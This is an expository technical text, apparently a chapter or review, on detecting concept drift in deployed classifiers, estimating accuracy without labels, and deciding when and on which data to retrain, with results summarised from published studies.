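A fair comparison of drift detectors needs real data in which the time of each change is known. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) created such data from seven real datasets. They shuffled each one to remove any drift it already had, then introduced one change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each type of change. An alarm counted as correct if it came within a set number of cases of the change, which ranged from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. They tuned each detector on six datasets and tested it on the seventh.

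The table gives F1 scores for abrupt changes with a Hoeffding tree as the classifier. Here F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes that were detected. STEPD compares accuracy on recent cases with accuracy on older ones, and SEED, like ADWIN, searches for the best place to cut its window.

| Detector | One class relabelled | One class made rarer | Features reordered | High values of a feature removed |
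|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| CUSUM | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

SEED and STEPD were the most consistent of the 14 detectors, but their scores were still low. Gradual changes were even harder to detect. When one class was gradually relabelled, SEED's detection rate was 59%, and only 23% of its alarms were correct. GMA detected nearly every change of every type, but more than 90% of its alarms were false. A detector can score low without missing anything important, because some changes, such as removing the high values of one feature, may hardly affect the classifier's errors.

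How well a drift detector works depends heavily on the classifier and on how noisy its errors are, so a ranking from one classifier is a weak basis for choosing a detector for another. In Cerqueira and colleagues' additional results on the electricity data with one class relabelled, Page-Hinkley scored 0.02 with the Hoeffding tree but 0.78 with a boosted ensemble, level with STEPD and just below SEED's 0.82. In Minato and colleagues' simulations, it detected 86% of changes with a Hoeffding tree, on streams where the classifier made no errors before the change. These results cast doubt on Cerqueira and colleagues' conclusion that Page-Hinkley has fundamental limitations, which they based on its poor performance even after tuning.

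Khan and Sadaoui's comparison of 15 methods shows smaller differences, but it measures the AUC of the classifier rather than the accuracy of the alarms. On the electricity data, nine of the eleven single detectors gave naive Bayes an AUC of 0.75. On the artificial streams, most combinations of a single detector and a classifier averaged between 0.55 and 0.63, not far above guessing, while the adaptive random forest reached about 0.94. It lost this lead on the two real streams, where it averaged 0.73 with Hoeffding trees, while AUE, an ensemble that reweights its members after each block of data, averaged 0.88. Both ensembles' results are weak evidence about drift detection, because an ensemble can follow a change without identifying it.

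The benchmark and the Blind Spot experiments also supplied every label immediately after the prediction. Detection delays are measured in labelled cases, so they don't include any time spent waiting for labels. If a lender decides 1,000 applications a day and learns after six months who has missed payments, a CUSUM monitor that needs 208 labelled cases will raise its alarm about six months and five hours after the change. By then the lender will have made some 180,000 decisions with the outdated classifier.

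## Can a failing classifier be noticed before the true labels arrive?

A lender who waits six months to learn which borrowers repay can still monitor incoming applications, and unusual ones may be an early sign that the classifier is failing. But if only the labelling rule P(Y|X) changes, the distribution of applications stays the same, and so do the distributions of the classifier's predictions and confidence, because it computes both from the applications. No test of these can detect the change, so every method that works without labels has to assume something about the shift.

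### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues made this limit precise in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Suppose developers know the source distribution perfectly, labels included, and know exactly how often each input occurs in the target. They can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions leave a single possible labelling rule there. If two rules remain possible, a classifier could give each input a class that is more likely under the first rule than under the second. That classifier would be more accurate under the first rule, and developers cannot tell from the data which rule holds.

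Knowing that the shift is of a familiar type does not help much without knowing which one. In the earlier disease example, the same rise in positive tests left accuracy at 90% under label shift but lowered it to about 78% under covariate shift, so a method that estimates accuracy correctly in one case must get it wrong in the other.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test checks whether two groups of cases could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Using one to detect a failing classifier assumes that harmful changes alter the classifier's inputs and that most input changes are harmful.

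The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares old and new cases on one feature at a time. For every value of the feature, it finds the share of old cases and the share of new cases at or below that value, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares. With many features, some gaps will be large by chance. If 32 independent features each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 0.16% per feature. Testing features separately also misses changes in how they relate to each other. If age and blood pressure each keep their old distribution but stop rising together, neither feature's test will detect the change.

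Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It needs a similarity score k, which is 1 for two identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = (average k between old cases) + (average k between new cases) − 2 × (average k between an old and a new case)

If both groups come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger result could be due to chance, developers shuffle the cases between the groups many times and count how often a random split gives a result at least as large.

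A third option is to train a domain classifier on half the cases to tell old ones from new ones, then test it on the other half. If the distributions are the same, it should do no better than chance, so 59 correct answers out of 100 would be enough to show a difference at the 5% significance level in a one-sided test.

The fourth option is to test the deployed classifier's outputs, for example with a KS test on the probability it gives to each class. Lipton and colleagues justified this for label shift, where a change in class frequencies must change the distribution of predictions if the confusion matrix is invertible.

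Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They added noise to images, rotated and shifted them, altered them adversarially (to fool a classifier), and removed images of one class. They varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected, and repeated the experiments on five random splits. The table gives the share of shifts detected at the 5% level, by number of new images.

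| Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS on the raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on the raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Frequencies of the predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |

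Testing the probabilities worked best overall, and most classifiers already produce them. The domain classifier did badly on small samples, where it had only half the cases to learn from. Even the best test missed many shifts. With 1,000 images, the test on probabilities detected the removal of images of one class only 40% of the time, although this is a label shift, the case for which output tests have a theoretical justification. It detected slight noise 10% of the time even with 10,000 images.

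### Significant but harmless

Larger samples make a test more sensitive, but also more likely to react to changes that do not matter. In a KS test at the 5% level with n cases in each group, a gap is significant if it exceeds about

1.36 × √(2/n)

The smallest difference between the groups that triggers an alarm is 19 percentage points with 100 cases per group, 1.9 points with 10,000, and 0.19 points with a million. A company with a million customers a month will therefore get an alarm if the share of customers under 40 rises from 30% to 30.3%, a change that could hardly affect a classifier's accuracy.

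Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts in their own data. In one experiment, the old images showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The tests flagged the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also flagged the standard split of MNIST into training and test images, which researchers had assumed to be random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

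Whether a monitor raises an alarm also depends on what it measures. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, studied two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each network summarises an image as 1,024 numbers, which its last layer turns into a score for each disease. The researchers changed the 1,024 numbers only in ways that do not affect the scores. An MMD test on a compressed version of the numbers raised an alarm in all six experiments, and an MMD test on the scores raised none. When the researchers altered the images themselves, for example by blurring or darkening them, the test on the compressed numbers raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations and the test on the scores for 52%.

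The size of the change in the network's internal numbers predicted how much worse its probabilities became no better than always guessing the average loss. The change in its average probabilities was the best predictor. But for losses in AUC and F1, a signal from the internal numbers was the best predictor, so stable outputs do not prove that a classifier is safe. Both classifiers had also failed to reach a minimum AUC that the researchers set in advance, and the alterations were artificial, so the experiment is better evidence about what monitors respond to than about how often they would raise alarms in a hospital.

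### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods estimate accuracy directly, without testing whether the inputs have changed. The simplest uses the classifier's average confidence as the estimate. If the classifier is 90% confident on average, and its confidence is calibrated in the new setting, it is right 90% of the time. Shifts tend to break this calibration, as in the blood-cell study, where the classifiers stayed confident while their accuracy fell.

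Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy by counting low-confidence cases instead of treating confidence as the probability of being correct. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 held-out source cases wrong. The developers choose a threshold so that exactly 100 of these cases have a confidence below it, though they need not be the same 100. If 180 of 1,000 new cases then fall below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 82%. This estimate is correct only if the number of cases below the threshold still matches the number of errors.

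ATC estimated accuracy fairly well on many image datasets. On natural variations of ImageNet, its estimates were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On satellite images, the errors were 2.7 and 12.8 points. ATC did much worse when the new images showed unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class, such as a breed of dog missing from the training data. Its average error on four such datasets ranged from 7 to 18 points, although the other methods did even worse.

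ATC fails worst when a classifier is confidently wrong. Suppose a new scanner makes the classifier mislabel 300 of 1,000 X-rays with 99% confidence, and only 50 X-rays fall below the threshold. ATC then estimates an accuracy of 95%, when the true accuracy is at most 70%. ATC also cannot detect a change in the labelling rule alone, so it would have missed the 8-point loss in the earlier example of randomly flipped labels.

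### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Two networks agree on an input if they predict the same class, so measuring agreement requires no labels. Miller and colleagues found that models' source and target accuracies often lie on a line. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that when they do, the source and target agreement rates of pairs of networks also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Developers can therefore find the line from unlabelled data and use it to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

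For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84% of source inputs and 69% of target inputs, and another pair agrees on 97.7% and 93.3%. On the normal-curve scale used earlier, the target value is 0.5 lower than the source value for both pairs. A network with 90% accuracy on source inputs should then have about 78% accuracy on target inputs.

The table compares the average error of three estimates, in percentage points. The last column shows how well a line fits the agreement between networks.

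| Target images | Average confidence | ATC | Agreement | R² of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test set for CIFAR-10 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.997 |
| Later satellite images | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.995 |
| Tumour images, new hospital | 13.3 | 11.9 | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 4.5 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 0.42 |

The main advantage over ATC is that developers know not to trust the estimate if agreement does not lie on a line. The tumour and wildlife images failed this check, and the estimates were less accurate there. The method needs several networks, but Baek and colleagues found that saved versions from a single training run can be enough, with average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests. The method does not work for other kinds of model, such as random forests, whose agreement follows a different line from their accuracy.

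All of this assumes that the link between agreement and accuracy, which Baek and colleagues observed but did not derive, also holds for the new shift. The link would fail if all the networks had learned the same shortcut, because they could then agree on images from a new scanner and all be wrong. It would also fail if the labelling rule changed, because accuracy could fall while the networks' agreement stayed the same.

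### Testing for harmful shift only

A hospital that only wants an alarm that goes off when its classifier gets worse, and stays silent otherwise, may not need to estimate the classifier's exact accuracy. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) proposed a test for this, called Detectron, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. It trains new classifiers to match the original on the training data but contradict it on the new, unlabelled cases. The new classifiers rarely manage this when the new cases resemble the old ones, because contradicting the original on them also causes errors on the training data. Disagreement is easy on unfamiliar cases, since the training data do little to constrain how they are classified.

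Detectron trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the new cases that the earlier ones did not contradict. Its loss function gives less weight to contradicting all the new cases together than to classifying one more training case correctly. It also runs the same procedure 100 times on held-out source data, and raises an alarm if the share of new cases contradicted is above the 95th percentile of the shares from those runs.

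The test assumes covariate shift. It also assumes that the classifier is likely to be wrong on inputs whose labels the training data don't determine, which may not be true.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, D3M, that does not need the training data once the classifier is in use. It learns a distribution of possible last layers for the network, samples many of them, and records the highest rate at which any sample disagrees with the network's usual predictions. The table shows how often four tests detected real shifts that lowered accuracy, using 10 or 50 new cases. The domain classifier in the table is another version of the test described above.

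| Test | Tumours, 10 | Tumours, 50 | New CIFAR-10, 10 | New CIFAR-10, 50 | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | 16% | 87% | 7% | 12% | 13% | 46% |
| Domain classifier | 11% | 59% | 3% | 4% | 15% | 98% |
| Detectron | 97% | 96% | 37% | 83% | 24% | 82% |
| D3M | 89% | 99% | 40% | 74% | 38% | 69% |

Detectron detected the move to a new hospital from ten tumour images, far fewer than the older tests needed. A variant that uses the entropy of the predictions did better on the heart disease data, detecting 45% of shifts with 10 patients and all of them with 50. D3M's results are less impressive than they look, because its false alarm rate was set at 10%, while the figures it was compared with are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published for 5%. Its detection rate on heart disease also varied widely between training runs.

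Accuracy fell in all of these benchmarks, so they cannot show whether a test ignores harmless shifts. The researchers also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model trained on pre-2018 data to predict deaths within 14 days. The model's performance hardly changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they instead trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell clearly and D3M detected the shift.

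### Fourteen datasets, half of them harmless

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of false alarms. Its monitor, CALD, is for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. CALD briefly fine-tunes the model's output layers to stay correct on a set of labelled old cases while contradicting the model's own predictions on the new ones. These aims conflict when the new cases resemble the old, which keeps the loss on the old cases high. When the new cases are different, the model can do both, so that loss falls and triggers the alarm.

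The researchers tested CALD on 14 datasets with two models, TabPFN and TabICL, using batches of 128 new cases. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which split the datasets into two groups of seven. Every monitor had a false alarm rate of 5% on unshifted data. The table shows the average results for each group.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
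|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Model's highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth, which uses the model's gradients | 76% | 36% |
| Distance to the nearest old cases | 86% | 86% |

The paper concludes that none of the 15 older methods matches CALD's balance between detection and false alarms. By these averages, though, CALD's lead is small with TabICL, and it has no lead over GradOrth with TabPFN. Harmless shifts also set off CALD about half the time, even with a 5% false alarm rate on unshifted data. Some of those alarms may have been useful, since CALD raised one on nearly every batch of the bank marketing data, which counted as harmless although accuracy fell by 4.4 points.

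The paper explains why a monitor that compares features cannot respond only to shifts that reduce accuracy. Under covariate shift, accuracy changes only if the share of inputs from regions where the model makes mistakes changes. The monitor also responds to shifts among inputs that the model always gets right, and it cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift without labels. CALD does not cover concept shift or pure label shift.

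Another approach is to train a second model to estimate the classifier's errors. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Amoukou and colleagues did this in 2024 and used the estimates to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. The approach assumes that the second model stays reliable under a shift that may be making the classifier less accurate.

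Inputs can also change because of a fault in the data rather than a change in the population. Suppose the share of loan applications with no recorded income rises from 2% to 20%. The lender may have attracted more self-employed customers, or a data feed may have broken. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both kinds of change on old data with known labels to estimate the model's current performance. For a broken feed, the lender could delete incomes from old applications and measure how much accuracy falls. For a new mix of customers, it could give more weight to old applications that already lacked a recorded income. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved the estimates, including estimates of how much a repair would help. The approach depends on knowing which mechanism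 changed.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tracked drift alongside the performance of a classifier for 14 conditions on chest X-rays. The study used 239,235 X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, before and after COVID-19 arrived. Its main monitor applied MMD to a compressed version of each image together with the classifier's outputs.

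The monitor detected the first wave of COVID-19 and, after a delay, its end. The classifier's AUC, averaged over all conditions, stayed about the same throughout. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance alone is a poor way to detect data drift. For a hospital that mainly wants to know whether its classifier still works, the result also shows that a medically important change in the inputs can set off an alarm even when the classifier's performance has not measurably dropped.

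But a stable average AUC is not very reassuring, because it can hide a fall for one condition and does not show whether a fixed threshold now produces more errors. When the researchers artificially changed the share of patients from each hospital site, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions were more likely to change.

The monitor was also more sensitive to some changes than to others. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65, and the researchers could not explain the difference. It detected a 40% increase in male patients when each group had 4,000 X-rays, but did not detect any increase they tried when each group had 500. A small clinic could need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and the true labels might arrive by then.

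### Labelling a small random sample

If an expert can supply the right answers, labelling a few current cases avoids most of these assumptions. The cases must be a random sample of those the classifier now handles, and the expert's labels must be right. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error from 200 labels is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.042

or about 4 percentage points. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, a sample of 200 will probably show it, whether the cause is new inputs, a changed labelling rule or both. A fall to 88% could easily go unnoticed. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

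The margin of error is wider for a rare class. If 10% of patients are ill, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 ill patients, and the margin for a sensitivity of 90% is about 13 points. The hospital could label extra patients from the groups it cares about, as long as it reweights them when calculating overall accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that a domain classifier finds most unlike the old data. This is a quick way to check whether unfamiliar cases cause errors, but accuracy on them may be much worse than overall accuracy.

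Repeating such a check also raises the risk of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks. The test computes an upper bound on the source error and a lower bound on the target error, which it updates as labels arrive, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. Unlike the error-stream detectors in the previous section, it can run indefinitely with, say, a 5% total risk of a false alarm. It requires independent cases but allows their distribution to keep changing.

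In the simulations, a source sample of 1,000 cases put the upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error, and the tolerance was 5 points. A classifier with a measured error of 10% would therefore trigger an alarm only once its target error was demonstrably above 17.5%. In tests of a digit classifier on blurred, scribbled-on and shifted images, only the shifted images consistently set off the alarm, although these looked the least damaged to a person.

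This guarantee makes the test slow to raise an alarm after a long period of low error, because under drift the test tracks the average error over all target cases so far. If the classifier has made errors on 10% of 2,000 labelled cases and its error rate then jumps to 30%, the average passes 17.5% only after another 1,200 labels. Starting a new test at regular intervals shortens the delay, but the probability of ever raising a false alarm is then no longer limited.

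Unlabelled cases can make an error estimate from a small labelled sample more precise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones produced by another model. In the simplest version, developers estimate the error rate from synthetic labels on, say, 10,000 cases, then correct it using 200 cases that have both kinds of label. If the synthetic labels give an error rate of 12% overall and 11% on those 200 cases, where the true rate is 15%, the corrected estimate is 16%. With two classes and synthetic labels that are right 98% of the time, the margin of error falls from about 4 percentage points to about 2. Poor synthetic labels make the estimate less precise, but the paper's limit on false alarms still holds.

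None of this helps if the label does not exist yet. A radiologist can read 200 X-rays this week, but no expert can say today which borrowers will repay. A lender could use a missed first payment as an early substitute for default, but this assumes that missed first payments still predict default as well as they used to.

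## When should a classifier be retrained, and on which data?

Retraining replaces the old model with one fitted to more recent labelled cases. Developers have to decide how much old data to include, because old cases may follow an outdated labelling rule while recent ones may be too few to learn from. They also have to decide when a new model is worth the computing, labelling and staff time it requires.

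### How far back to go

Suppose a classifier learns from the n most recent labelled cases, and the probability of any event changes by at most Δ from one case to the next. With a short window, the model picks up chance patterns in its few examples. This sampling error is roughly √(d/n), where d measures how complex the possible rules are. With a long window, some of the cases are up to n steps out of date, and this staleness adds an error of up to roughly Δn. The total is

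√(d/n) + Δn

Lengthening the window lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its slope is zero:

Δ − ½√d × n^(−3/2) = 0, so n = (d / 4Δ²)^(1/3)

With d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the best window is about 630 cases. The table gives the two errors in percentage points for this and other windows.

| Window (cases) | Sampling error | Staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.6 | 1.0 | 32.6 |
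| 315 | 17.8 | 3.2 | 21.0 |
| 630 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,260 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 21.5 |
| 5,000 | 4.5 | 50.0 | 54.5 |

These are rough upper limits with the constants left out, so they can't be used to predict an actual error rate. They still show that a window half or twice the best length adds little error, while one eight times too long adds a great deal. If drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the total error doubles.

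Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace this analysis to work that includes Helmbold and Long's papers of 1991 and 1994. That work led to Long's 1998 result that the achievable error is of the order of (dΔ)^(1/3), and that no method can do better in general. Halving the error therefore requires drift to be eight times slower. Helmbold and Long's earlier guarantee was stronger because it assumed that one of the available rules is always exactly right.

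The formula is hard to use directly because Δ is unknown. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses the window without it. The algorithm starts with the latest case and keeps doubling the window as long as no available classifier has a clearly different error rate on the last n cases than on the last 2n. A clear difference means that something has changed, so the algorithm stops. Its guaranteed error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. However, the proof multiplies the sampling error by 21, and checking every available classifier can be very hard for complex models. In practice, a developer might do better to try several window lengths and compare the resulting models on the newest labelled cases.

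### What to do with older cases

A window gives each case either full weight or none, which can discard useful data. In Gower-Winter and colleagues' comparison, a forest trained on all past cases beat one trained only on recent cases in eight of eleven streams.

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, compared the same choices on small tables whose rows came from successive periods. On ten real datasets, the tree ensemble CatBoost had an average AUC of 0.794 on later periods when it trained on all earlier ones, and 0.752 when it trained on only the most recent of them. On eight artificial datasets, which mostly had stronger drift, training on only the most recent period did better, with an AUC of 0.684 against 0.613. Keeping all the data and adding the period as a feature did better than either on the artificial datasets (0.73) and about as well as keeping all the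 data without it on the real ones (0.796). With the period as a feature, the model can learn which patterns have changed and still use old cases to learn the others.

Another option is to give older cases less weight. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) derives the best weights by minimising the sum of the mismatch between the next period and the weighted mix of past ones, and sampling noise, which grows when a few cases carry most of the weight. Every case should count equally if noise dominates, but if change dominates, the best weights depend on how the changes follow one another, and can either favour the latest period or decline exponentially with age. The theory assumes that drift consists of many small, random changes with a stable pattern, so it does not cover a sudden break.

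Jeong and colleagues tested their case weights on the yearbook photographs from Wild-Time by refitting the last layer of existing networks. Accuracy rose for ten of eleven training methods, including from 80.9% to 84.0% for ordinary training. Some of that gain may come from refitting the layer, regardless of the weights used. In a regression task that involved predicting the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices, their weights beat both equal weighting and training on only the last ten weeks. They did no better than ordinary exponential weights, which halve each time a case ages by a fixed half-life, such as nine weeks. A developer who wants to weight cases by age can therefore start with exponential weights and tune only the half-life.

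Ensembles weight models instead of cases. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) describes two early versions. SEA (2001) trains one classifier on each block of data and, once the ensemble is full, replaces the member that does worst on the latest block. AWE (2003) weights every member by its performance on the latest block, so a model trained on last winter's data can regain influence the next winter.

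The same paper compared six retraining strategies on five datasets. Retraining on a sliding window was often the most accurate but needed frequent updates and many labels. Retraining only for the regions of the data where errors had risen cut the retraining effort by up to 75%, with competitive accuracy. However, the researchers created the drift by shifting clusters of cases in static datasets, which suits this regional method because it also works cluster by cluster.

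### Anticipating the next change

All of these methods prepare a classifier for conditions already present in past data. If doctors' threshold for diagnosing a disease was 50, 52 and 54 in three successive years, the best guess for the fourth year may be 56, although no past case was diagnosed using that threshold.

Drift-Resilient TabPFN is meant to extrapolate in this way. Like the original TabPFN, it learns from artificial tables. Helli and colleagues generated each table from a random network of causes and effects, and used a second random network to change the strength of some effects from one period to the next. After training on about 30 million such tables, the model receives labelled cases with their periods and predicts the labels of cases from later periods.

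On the artificial test datasets, the method reached an AUC of 0.844, compared with 0.749 for the best alternative. On the ten real datasets, the AUCs were 0.822 and 0.820, and the difference was well within the margin of error. Accuracy on the real data rose somewhat more, from 71.2% to 73.6%, and the model's confidence matched its accuracy better. The large gains on artificial data suggest that the method can extrapolate a regular trend, but real drift may seldom be so regular. The method also handles only small to moderate datasets, and past trends would not have predicted the pandemic.

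### A timetable against alarms

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared four retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs. The first retrained on a fixed schedule, the second when the error rate over a recent window passed a threshold (27% over 200 cases on the artificial data), and the third when the drift detector ADWIN raised an alarm. The fourth never retrained. The first three could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream, and each new model took over after a delay of 11, 105 or 520 cases. Further runs used delays from 3 to 2,050 cases.

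The artificial streams had 10,000 cases and changed halfway through. The change was abrupt, gradual over 1,000 cases, or recurring, with the labelling rule switching back and forth every 1,000 cases. Two real datasets, on network intrusions and loan defaults, supplied streams of 50,000 cases. The classifier was always linear, and each label arrived immediately after the prediction.

The retraining policy made almost no difference when the deployed model also learned incrementally from every new case, because the model had already adapted to the drift by the time a full retrain could help. None of 54 comparisons showed a difference of more than 2 points, the paper's threshold for practical significance. On the artificial streams, accuracy after the change was between 77.1% and 77.4% for all four policies, and never retraining was nominally the best.

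With models frozen between retrains, the policy mattered a great deal. The table gives accuracy after the change on the artificial streams, in percent.

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The schedule beat the two alarm-based policies by 8.6 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, the error threshold beat the schedule by 4.1 points, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on both real datasets, though each dataset had only three versions of the stream.

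On all three datasets, incremental learning with no retraining outperformed models that were frozen between scheduled retrains. It reached 77.4% on the artificial streams and 96.0% on the intrusion data, while the scheduled models averaged 65.8% and 84.4%. The gap was narrow on the loan data, at 71.5% to 70.4%.

### Why the alarms did badly

The error threshold usually used up its retraining budget too early. With abrupt drift and the shortest deployment delay, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrains before the change and none afterwards. The three budgets also average 11.7 retrains, so noise must have triggered every retrain allowed.

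A slower pipeline raised this policy's accuracy under abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly above the schedule's average. A retrain could not start while another was in progress, so a delay of 520 cases left the policy with some retrains to use after the change. A minimum interval between retrains might have had the same effect without slowing deployment.

Dasari presents the wasted budget as a basic weakness of thresholds, but the threshold value used may be partly to blame. The 27% trigger was set just above an error rate of 23.8%, measured in baseline runs before the change. That rate is close to the error of the incrementally updated models, and the paper reports no separate calibration for frozen ones. Even on its best type of drift, the schedule left frozen models with an error of about 29% after the change, so a frozen model could probably set off the trigger without any drift.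 The calibration was also supposed to allow at most one false alarm before the change, but the frozen models produced many times that number.

ADWIN had the opposite problem. Under gradual drift it used only 30% of its budget with frozen models, because errors rose too slowly to produce a clear contrast between older and newer cases. Its settings may have contributed too, since Dasari gave it a window of 500 cases. By the formula given earlier, a cut through the middle of that window detects a difference in error rate only if it is at least about 23 percentage points. If the error rate rises by 25 points over 1,000 cases, the two halves differ by about 6. Commonly used versions of ADWIN are more sensitive than the formula implies, but a longer window would still have made detection more likely.

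The scheduled policy made only about ten of its 20 budgeted retrains. Spread over 10,000 cases, the budget allowed one retrain every 500 cases, but with a delay of 520 cases, each was still in progress when the next was due, so the policy skipped every second one. The skipped retrains lowered performance by less than a point under abrupt and gradual drift and by 4.9 points under recurring drift. A schedule avoids this problem if the interval between retrains is longer than training and deployment take together.

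The design of the streams also helped the schedule. Each stream changed once, at its midpoint, so a policy that spread its retrains evenly always had about half of them left when the change came. Comparing policies by accuracy alone gave ADWIN no credit for the retrains it did not use. The linear model and immediate labels also made incremental learning about as easy as it can be. The study is good evidence that a schedule is a sensible default for frozen models when nobody has tuned the alarms carefully, but it does not show that a schedule would outperform a well-set alarm.

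The study compared only datasets where drift did harm, so its results apply to cases where retraining is worth considering. It excluded a collection of 590,000 card transactions because a fraud classifier did not consistently get worse, even though 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly between the first half and the second. Retraining whenever the features shifted would have produced new models that were not needed. ADWIN, which monitors the classifier's errors, used up its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations on this dataset. Dasari attributes this to the rarity of fraud.

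### Deciding by cost

An alarm gives no indication of whether a retrain would pay for itself. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the total cost over a number of periods as

α × (number of retrains) + (sum of the error rates in all periods)

where α is the cost of a retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. Suppose a retrain costs $2,000, an error costs $10, and the classifier makes 10,000 predictions a week. Then α is 2,000/100,000 = 0.02. A retrain is worthwhile if it lowers the error rate by more than 2 points in one week, or by more than half a point in each of four weeks.

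If the error rate of a frozen model rises steadily by b per period, this way of counting also gives a schedule. Retraining every m periods costs about α/m + bm/2 per period, which is lowest when

m = √(2α/b)

With α = 0.02 and the error rate rising by 0.1 percentage points a week, the best interval is about six weeks. If retraining became four times as expensive, the interval would only double.

Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how many retrains can be worthwhile over T periods:

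number of retrains ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is the largest difference in error rate between models from successive periods on the same data. If L is 0.2 points, T is 10 weeks and a retrain costs $20,000, then α is 0.2 and the limit is zero. We can check this with a model retrained in week 5. It would be at most 1 point better than the original in each of the six remaining weeks, so the total gain would be at most 6 points, while the retrain costs the equivalent of 20.

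Regol and colleagues' method for the general case forecasts how accurate current and future models will be. It fits a simple regression to the performance of past models, of which a company may have only ten or twenty, and accounts for the forecast's uncertainty. It beat existing methods on seven datasets, two of them artificial. They argue that policies based on drift detectors retrain far too often when retraining is expensive.

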